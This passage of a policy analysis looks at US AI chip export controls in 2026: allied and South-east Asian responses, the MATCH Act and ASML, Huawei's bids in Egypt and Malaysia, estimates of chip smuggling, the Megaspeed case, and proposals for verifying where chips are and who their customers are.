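Better evidence will come during 2027 from the number of empty data halls, the rents operators can charge and the investment Malaysia approves. Investment approvals up to September cannot show the effect of a rule BIS issued in November.

#### What the governments said

None of the four South-east Asian governments has refused to cooperate. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving American goods on to China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment.

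Singapore gave the most careful answer. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which two ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The ministries were also talking to Washington about "trusted access for Singapore companies", which sounds like a request for something close to the American exemption.

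Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation of diverted chips despite repeated requests. The US relies on Singapore's police and customs officers to find out where servers went, so this grievance could do it more harm than a critical speech would.

In Brazil, whether a data centre needs a licence may depend on what customers do with the chips. TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in a data centre in the state of Ceará. Garekar says the recommender exemption may cover TikTok's local operations. If the site were later used to train language models, its operator could need a data-centre licence.

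#### Who gains from the exemption

Garekar describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Licensing can cost their local competitors a lot even when BIS approves every application. Suppose a Malaysian company has a finished building and customers for 10,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour. The chips would earn about $263 million a year, so waiting three months for a licence would cost the company about $66 million in revenue. An American competitor next door could start at once and would take some of the customers.

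This cost falls on local operators more than on the countries as a whole, because an American data centre in Johor also employs electricians and pays for electricity. But a government that wants its own companies to run its computing infrastructure will care a great deal about who owns the data centres. The exemption also makes it harder to believe that security is Washington's only motive. Supporters can answer that BIS can inspect and punish an American company far more easily than a foreign one. That is true, but it would equally justify exempting foreign companies that agreed to the same inspections.

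### The MATCH Act

Because Malaysia and Singapore buy American technology, Washington can set conditions on what they receive. But the United States needs technology that the Netherlands and Japan sell, and their governments expect to decide for themselves where it goes. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would limit their freedom to decide. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026.

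Under the bill, Washington would first negotiate, giving allied governments a limited time to match American controls on selling chipmaking tools to China and servicing those already there. If a government missed the deadline, the United States would impose the controls itself by applying its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology. BIS used a similar approach with South Korea in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to Korean tools and memory but left open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

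ASML already needs Dutch permission to export its most advanced machines and does not sell them to China. The MATCH Act is aimed at older models that ASML may still sell there. The limits on servicing would go further than a ban on new sales, because they would affect machines that Chinese chipmakers have already paid for. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, and its output would fall without them. Nobody outside the factories can say how fast, because Chinese engineers would maintain the machines as best they could and other suppliers would sell them some of the parts.

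#### What happened to the timetable

Early on 8 December, it seemed the MATCH Act might not pass in 2026. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, considered the act too broad and thought it might drop out of the annual defence bill. Later that day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, which included the MATCH Act.

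Gallego may have got part of what he wanted, since McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the version in the defence bill is softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that companies may now sell to China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports, adds that the measure would still press allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese factories. It also reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The measure would now be delayed until 2027 only if Congress removed it or failed to pass the defence bill.

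#### European objections

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the MATCH Act. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the rules already in place. Jetten also said Europe must be able to decide its own economic future. ASML publicly opposed the bill too, warning of knock-on effects for the whole chip industry, according to Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*. Some are likely, because many Chinese factories with ASML machines make ordinary chips for cars and household appliances, and European manufacturers buy these chips.

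Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Germany has a direct interest, because Zeiss and Trumpf, two of ASML's most important suppliers, are German. Several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

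Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from the European ones. ASML's sales to Chinese companies on American restriction lists more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, but those sales were legal if they complied with Dutch licensing. Supporters of the MATCH Act could therefore agree with Šefčovič on every figure. They disagree with him about which sales the law should forbid, and better European enforcement would not settle that.

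Šefčovič also offered closer coordination on an equal footing, and none of the European governments has threatened to drop its existing controls. Their opposition so far is about who decides, but it could become more serious if Washington overrode them, because Dutch officials would then have less reason to put effort into enforcing a policy their government had publicly opposed.

#### How much ASML could lose

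Morningstar, an investment research firm, said the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, according to the Associated Press. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion, or roughly €8.3 billion. These figures amount to between 15% and 25% of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Both estimates predate the softened text and may be too high for a bill that covers only some tools.

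ASML could eventually lose much less than the sales at risk. Morningstar also said that ASML could redirect most of those sales, because customers elsewhere want its machines. If €6 billion of Chinese sales were at risk and ASML found other buyers for three quarters of them, it would lose €1.5 billion, less than 5% of its 2025 sales. That would hurt, but the Dutch lawmaker who called the act "disastrous" for ASML would be exaggerating.

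Servicing is different, because ASML cannot redirect the maintenance of a machine in Shanghai to a customer in Taiwan. The servicing limits could also worry buyers outside China, who expect to use a lithography machine for decades and would have to consider whether Washington might one day cut off their spare parts too. That worry would be weak in Taiwan and stronger in a country with uncertain relations with the United States.

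Japan's toolmakers, including Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, could lose business too. Tokyo Electron may find the lost business harder to replace than ASML would, since it has direct American competitors for much of what it sells. But a common ban would stop those competitors from complaining that Tokyo Electron takes orders they have to refuse.

#### What allied law permits

A government that agreed with the MATCH Act might still be unable to carry it out in time. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* compares the legal powers of the United States and its allies as they stood in early 2025.

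| What the government wants to control | United States | Netherlands and EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goods, such as a type of tool | Yes | Yes, member states can add goods for reasons of public security | Yes |
| Sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| Services by its own citizens | Yes, including support for advanced chipmaking in China | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
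| Goods made abroad with its technology | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The Netherlands and Japan have both used their power over listed goods. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for some previously uncontrolled tools, and Japan did the same for 23 types. CSIS therefore thinks allies have done less than Washington wants partly because they lack political will, and not only because they lack legal powers. Japan, for example, reportedly chose not to review applications for its new licences under a presumption of denial.

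The gaps in the table matter most for servicing. A Dutch minister can probably stop exports of spare parts by adding them to a list of goods. But stopping an ASML engineer from repairing a machine with parts already in China would require controls on services, and CSIS found that allied law allows these only in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The United States got around this problem in 2022 by declaring that work on advanced chips could support such weapons. Its allies do not interpret their own laws that way, and changing them would take time.

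The older international agreements offer no quick alternative. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses, adds items only by consensus, usually once a year. Russia is a member, and the arrangement's founding document rules out controls directed at any particular country.

A short negotiating window may not give a willing government enough time to change its law, but Chinese chipmakers can use a long one to stock up before the controls begin. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced controls in March 2023, and Japan's took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

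Even a fully cooperative ally may not be able to stop its companies from moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chemicals to South Korea. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Supporters of the MATCH Act can use this case to argue that allied controls need American law behind them, but the Dutch government objects to that backing.

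### Whether partner countries turn to Huawei

Microsoft's president warned in 2025 that customers would go to Chinese suppliers. Two offers from Chinese suppliers are public in some detail, but neither had led to a confirmed delivery by early December 2026.

#### Egypt

In August 2026 Huawei offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. The bid contained 2,008 accelerators, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) describes 1,408 Ascend 950s for training models and 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them.

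If all the chips were Ascend 950s, with a TPP of about 8,000 each, the project would have a total TPP of about 16 million. That is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and not far above the level at which a data centre with Chinese customers needs an American licence. The project would be useful to a government but tiny by the standards of a large AI company.

The State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Washington was alarmed because, according to Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), the sale would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres outside China, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and South-east Asia. Those failures are evidence that, for most of the period since the Diffusion Rule, foreign customers who could have bought from Huawei did not.

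China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Sisi to "expand cooperation" on AI and technology. The main deal appears to have gone to the United States instead, judging by the headline of Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026).

In *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics attributes Huawei's bid in Egypt to the controls. Egypt has needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, and Stout argues that slow licensing left an opening for a supplier that could offer chips, data centres, software and support together. A first installation would also train local engineers and make later sales easier, as happened with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

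The mechanism is plausible, but Stout gives no example of an Egyptian order that a licence delayed. American chip companies had also paid little attention to Egypt because it was a small market, which would have helped Huawei whatever the export rules were. Stout concedes that the bid provides little evidence about the control system as a whole.

#### Malaysia

Malaysia is a better test because it is already a large customer for American chips. In September it was leaning towards Huawei for an RM2 billion project (just under $500 million) that would give the government more control over national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, identifies the chip under consideration as the Ascend 910C and says the number of chips was unclear. Huawei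 also planned to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local partner companies over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026).

The November rule cannot explain Malaysia's interest because it came two months after that interest appeared. The Diffusion Rule may have contributed to the interest by showing how suddenly Washington could cap supplies. But a wish to keep government data out of American hands would explain the interest just as well, and faster licensing would not remove that wish.

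Washington had both courted and threatened buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably had them made with American technology without a licence. A Malaysian operator that also needed Nvidia's chips had to take the warning seriously.

By December, Malaysia had decided to build two separate AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim in late October to ask that American companies be included. 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the United States offered $50 million towards the American system. A group led by IBM, with Nvidia and Amazon's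 cloud business, would build it, and American chip restrictions would not affect it.

Malaysian officials did not welcome the request, according to the same summary. They had planned a single platform for government data, including secret data, and now have to work out how two systems will operate together and which data each will hold. The rivalry has placed a real but modest burden on a partner country. The offered $50 million is about a tenth of the original budget.

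In both countries, the prospect of a Huawei sale led Washington to make a better offer. Partner governments have so far gained more from Huawei as a bargaining tool than as a supplier. Tighter controls and threats do create an opening for Huawei, as the objection says, but Washington has been able to close much of it with money and exemptions. It could not do so if dozens of countries asked at once.

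#### Whether Huawei has chips to spare

Huawei can easily supply 2,008 chips, about 0.13% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Supplying a whole region would be much harder, since Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet existing demand.

If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, that would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.4% of what Nvidia makes in the same year, and Chinese customers would wait longer for their own chips. Pixel Magazine suggests that the Egyptian bid shows growing confidence in the supply of the Ascend 950DT, after Huawei struggled to make the 910C. But the 950DT needs fast memory, which is the scarcest input in Huawei's production.

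Beijing might accept the shortage at home to gain influence abroad. Supporters of the controls would have mixed feelings about that, because exports on this scale would spread Chinese technology while reducing China's own computing power. Every Ascend chip that runs in Cairo is one that DeepSeek or ByteDance cannot use. The danger to American suppliers would grow if Chinese memory production expanded enough for Huawei to supply buyers both at home and abroad, which on current estimates is unlikely before the end of the decade.

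### Whether allies get the chips that China does not

Supporters also answer partner countries' objections by arguing that chips are scarce, so these countries could buy the ones China may not. That supply is large compared with what most countries need. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would fill twelve national allocations under the Diffusion Rule.

The reply is strongest for countries with customers ready to pay. If China could buy freely, it would bid against German, Japanese and Indian companies for the same production, raising prices and waiting times for all of them.

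But no rule reserves the spare chips for allies. The supply conditions in the January 2026 rule and the Overwatch Act protect American customers, but not buyers in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia can sell to whoever pays most or orders earliest, which is often a large American cloud company. Partner countries may then rent the computing power from Microsoft or Amazon, which is enough for a company that needs to train a model but not for a government that wants to own the machines.

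For the five countries in the November rule, the licence requirement undermines the reply. Refusing chips to a Chinese company does not help a Malaysian operator that cannot import them either, or that loses a customer to an American competitor while waiting for a licence decision. The reply is stronger for chips already in Johor, since an operator that loses a Chinese tenant can offer them to someone else. If computing power is as scarce as supporters say, the operator should find a new tenant quickly.

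BIS could make the reply more convincing, with little loss of security, by quickly granting licences to operators that accept inspections and have no Chinese customers above the threshold. Singapore appears to be asking for such an arrangement, but Washington had not announced an answer by early December.

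## How much computing power gets through, and whether the shortage still binds

Quick licences for careful operators achieve little if less careful ones can get the same chips without a licence. Restricted American chips have reached Chinese companies in large numbers since 2022. If those companies can get most of the chips they want, tighter rules burden Malaysia and the Netherlands for little gain. The controls still achieve much of their purpose if Chinese companies get only a small amount compared with what American companies have.

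Chinese companies have had three ways to use chips that they may not import:

- **Smuggling.** Someone moves chips into China without the licence that American law requires.
- **Overseas subsidiaries.** A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips and runs them outside China.
- **Remote access.** A Chinese company rents chips abroad from an owner that is not Chinese. This was generally legal until November 2026, and smaller rentals, below 12 million TPP per data centre, still need no licence.

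The location of the chips matters for enforcement because BIS can pressure an operator in Johor that hopes to buy next year's chips, but it has almost no control over a server in Shenzhen.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. All the H20s that China imported before the US restricted them in April 2025 came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

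Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from each end. For the supply side, its researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

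smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged chips reached China, that makes 141,000. The true total would then be 564,000 if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, about 176,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI's simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives similar results for this side, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the spread comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI had to guess, partly from how much tax evasion and corporate fraud investigators uncover.

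Epoch AI made its demand-side estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, then adding an allowance for buyers who use no middleman. The median estimate was 700,000. The method follows earlier CNAS work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but its researchers called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

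The two sides agree fairly well, but the supply side depends heavily on two cases. The Supermicro prosecution accounts for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, accounts for about 111,000. Together they make up nearly 90% of the total. No court has ruled on either. Epoch AI cites a plea deal in one much smaller case, which involved 1,776 H100s.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of it may reflect ordinary servers or inconsistent record-keeping.

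In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. They point out that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. The prices are harder to explain this way, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

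All these estimates indicate large-scale smuggling, and Huang's old assurance that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China looks badly wrong. The estimates are much less useful for judging whether smuggling is growing, because the best-documented cases date from 2024 and 2025 and prosecutors have since broken up some of the largest alleged operations.

### The year of doubt over subsidiaries

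The gap over subsidiaries came from careless rule-making. BIS had required licences for chips bound for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for data-centre chips into a new section of the regulations, as part of its worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not make clear whether the older subsidiary requirement, now part of that rule, still applied.

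BIS answered the question on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, with guidance that the requirement still applies everywhere outside the United States because it predates the Diffusion Rule. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz that the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). On that view, sellers who shipped to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence in the meantime broke the law. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

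Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that went through this gap. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia may have received Nvidia's best processors for almost a year. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips got through, and links the gap to a 366% jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The jump is weak evidence because American cloud companies were also building there.

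The episode matters for the argument about vertical reach because the law gave the US government jurisdiction over all of these chips. The control failed because BIS did not issue a clear statement, which it could have done quickly.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most prominent case of suspected diversion, and it involves remote access as well as possible smuggling. The company rented chips in South-east Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) summarises reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. By comparison, Grunewald estimates that mainland China had received only about 40,000 H200s under the new American licences by November 2026.

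It is unclear whether some of the chips went to China. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many were in each place. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

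Megaspeed denies smuggling. It told the Associated Press that it operates lawfully and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Several public bodies have also looked into the company and reached narrower conclusions than the headlines suggest.

| Body | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US Bureau of Industry and Security | "Significant risk" that Megaspeed is or will become involved in diversion |
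| Singapore police, on the former chief executive, Alice Huang | Insufficient evidence of an offence over server declarations; a warning for giving police inaccurate information |
| Singapore police, on the company and six other people | Investigation still open |

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in a November filing, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes its reason. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the filing does not state that any diversion occurred. BIS can list a company without proving diversion, and it will now review any licence application for Megaspeed under a presumption of denial.

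Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reports in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that police were investigating whether servers shipped to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what companies declared in Singapore. The police needed records from other countries to find out, and have had little help from Supermicro, which supplied servers relevant to the inquiry.

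Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. His word carries less weight because he resigned in November after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and its investigation continues. GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026) reports that Nvidia has assigned supervision of export compliance to its independent directors and is recruiting a new head of compliance, who will report to a board committee.

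If Nvidia really found all the chips, Epoch AI's list of allegations shrinks by about 40%. But Grunewald cites an article in The Information in which two people who know Alice Huang said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Neither Singapore nor BIS has found that she did, and some of those chips may be the same ones Megaspeed bought.

### A small agency and large cases

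BIS has few resources for its job. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026 to cover every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to missile parts. Megaspeed's reported purchases alone were worth about 20 times the 2026 budget. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered South-east Asia and Australia.

In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, on charges that he ran a scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China, Fortune (2026) reports. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, though prosecutors also allege that most of the rest went there. Singapore has charged four people and four companies since February 2025 with offences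 that include fraud in buying servers.

Prosecutions usually come after the chips have been shipped, so a conviction may discourage other smugglers but doesn't stop the servers already running in Chinese data centres. Fines work better on companies with a large American business to protect, because they can't escape a penalty by closing and reopening under another name. Applied Materials, for example, agreed in 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments of chipmaking tools to SMIC.

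Large suppliers also respond to new rules before any inspections. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that, after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-east Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. A licence requirement can therefore have a large effect with few officials if most of the supply passes through a handful of companies that fear losing access to American technology.

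### How much computing power China has

China has much less computing power than the United States even if Epoch AI's highest smuggling estimate is right. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of around 22 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of the world's stock is deployed in the United States, which would be about 16.5 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories.

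| What counts as Chinese computing power | H100-equivalents | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips only | 1.2 million | 14 to 1 |
| With the low estimate of smuggling | 1.5 million | 11 to 1 |
| With the median estimate | 1.9 million | 9 to 1 |
| With the median estimate and 0.5 million rented abroad | 2.4 million | 7 to 1 |
| With the high estimate | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

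The rental figure is rough. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If smuggling supplied 0.66 million, rentals would have to supply about 0.5 million to reach that share.

These figures partly support both sides. Closing the leaks would cut China's supply of computing power by perhaps a third to a half. But even with the leaks, China has well under a fifth of what the United States has, so opponents who call the controls useless are exaggerating.

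### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

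At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs could put huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its chips just to meet customers' demand. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less.

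The tripled price of H200 servers on the mainland and the rush for workstation cards support developers' complaints of a shortage, even though developers have reasons to exaggerate it. A shortage excuses a weaker model, and complaining about it may persuade Beijing to approve more imports.

### Why the gap between models is small

Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of about seven months between 2023 and 2025. That seems too short if computing power matters and the United States has nine times as much as China.

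The puzzle becomes smaller once the speed of progress is taken into account. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of training methods, grows twelvefold a year. Epoch AI's past estimates of about fourfold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency imply roughly that rate. If two countries use equally good methods and progress equally fast, then

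lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(12)

A ratio of 9 to 1 gives a lag of about ten and a half months, compared with about eight and a half months at 6 to 1 and about 13 at 14 to 1. A very large advantage in chips therefore produces a modest lead in time, because the country behind reaches each level soon after the leader as long as both keep growing quickly.

By the same formula, ending smuggling altogether would raise the ratio from 9:1 to about 14:1 and lengthen the lag by about two months. Anthropic expects the American lead to grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes. Under the formula, 12 months is attainable, but 24 months would require a ratio of 144:1. Supporters who expect the longer lead need something besides chips to produce it, such as an end to distillation or AI systems that speed up their owners' research.

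This is a simple model, and national totals are a poor guide to the computing power available for any one training run. A Chinese lab can concentrate its chips on a single model, while the American supply is spread over several companies and hundreds of millions of users. That would shorten the lag at the frontier, and the shortage would instead show up as slower service, higher prices and fewer experiments, much as Lin described.

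Chinese models may also be close to American ones partly because some computing power gets past the controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that indicate Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

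### Whether scarcity taught efficiency

Opponents often argue that the shortage made Chinese labs better at engineering. DeepSeek's V3 is their best example. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, and DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which use less memory and are faster to process than 16-bit ones. Its engineers also wrote software to make up for the H800's links, which were slower because of the 2022 controls. A lab with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do that work.

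The controls probably deserve credit for that last improvement, but much less for the others. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had developed the idea of using only part of a model at a time years earlier, and every lab saves money by training more efficiently. DeepSeek also learned on American chips, since its parent company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began. In his 2024 interview, Liang estimated that Chinese labs could need up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. If so, almost two years of scarcity had not yet made them more efficient than their rivals.

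Supporters reply that efficiency helps whoever has more chips the most. If a Chinese lab has 10,000 chips and an American one has 100,000, a method that doubles what each chip can do gives them the equivalent of 20,000 and 200,000. The American lab gains ten times as much, and the ratio between them stays at ten to one. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American labs can copy them, while the leading American labs keep most of theirs secret.

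The reply works if what matters is the American lead, but less well if the danger is China having a particular capability at all. Suppose a model that can find serious software vulnerabilities takes the equivalent of 15,000 chips to train. The Chinese lab in the example could not build it before the new method but can afterwards, however many extra chips the American lab has. Efficiency gains therefore leave intact the case for using controls to delay China, but they undermine any hope of keeping a particular capability out of China permanently.

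### Checking where chips are

To track exported accelerators under the Chip Security Act, a company could have each chip exchange coded messages with a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost twice as far. The method does not need to find an exact address, because officials mostly want to know whether a chip has left the country.

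A location check would not show officials who is using a chip over the internet. It would work poorly for chips already sold without the necessary software, and a chip that stops responding may be in China or just switched off, so someone would still have to investigate. Foreign customers may also fear that an American server could disable a chip that reports to it. Beijing has already cited alleged security flaws in the H20 to discourage purchases.

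Even without new technology, inspectors can easily detect large-scale diversion by sampling. Suppose 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips are missing, as Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed suggested. If an inspector picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all ten are present is (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10, or about 1%. A few dozen more inspectors could therefore check many large buyers, but they would need the right to choose the chips and enter the sites. The visit BIS made to Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, and no foreign government has to let American officials into a private data centre.

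### Checking who the customer is

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "know your customer" scheme, like the checks banks make before opening an account, to enforce its existing rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule partly meets this need by requiring data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other countries concerned.

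Some past orders should have prompted suppliers to ask where the customer planned to run the servers. Grunewald describes a little-known Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity when Thailand had only a few hundred.

Checking only a buyer's formal ownership can miss its financial ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said its checks had found that Megaspeed was legally qualified and had no Chinese shareholders. Yet Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. Former American officials thought such ties should have ruled out the sales. Checking lenders and main customers as well as shareholders would catch more cases, but it would also delay honest buyers, especially small local operators without a compliance department.

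The companies best placed to make these checks also profit from the sales. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, asked in November whether Nvidia had been "pressing these seemingly illicit sales" to raise its earnings. Nvidia denies wrongdoing in its dealings with Megaspeed, but a seller that profits from every chip has little reason to look hard for grounds to refuse an order. Penalties for ignoring obvious warning signs would change that incentive at a lower cost than expanding BIS would.

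Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The November rule does not cover this computing power. The chips never leave the country, so their owner needs no export licence.

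## Chinese retaliation and what it has changed

When the United States closes a gap in its export controls, China can now retaliate with controls of its own. Chinese companies refine more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. American controls can therefore backfire even if Huawei does not grow, because American companies lose supplies they need and the United States may have to give up some of its controls to get them back.

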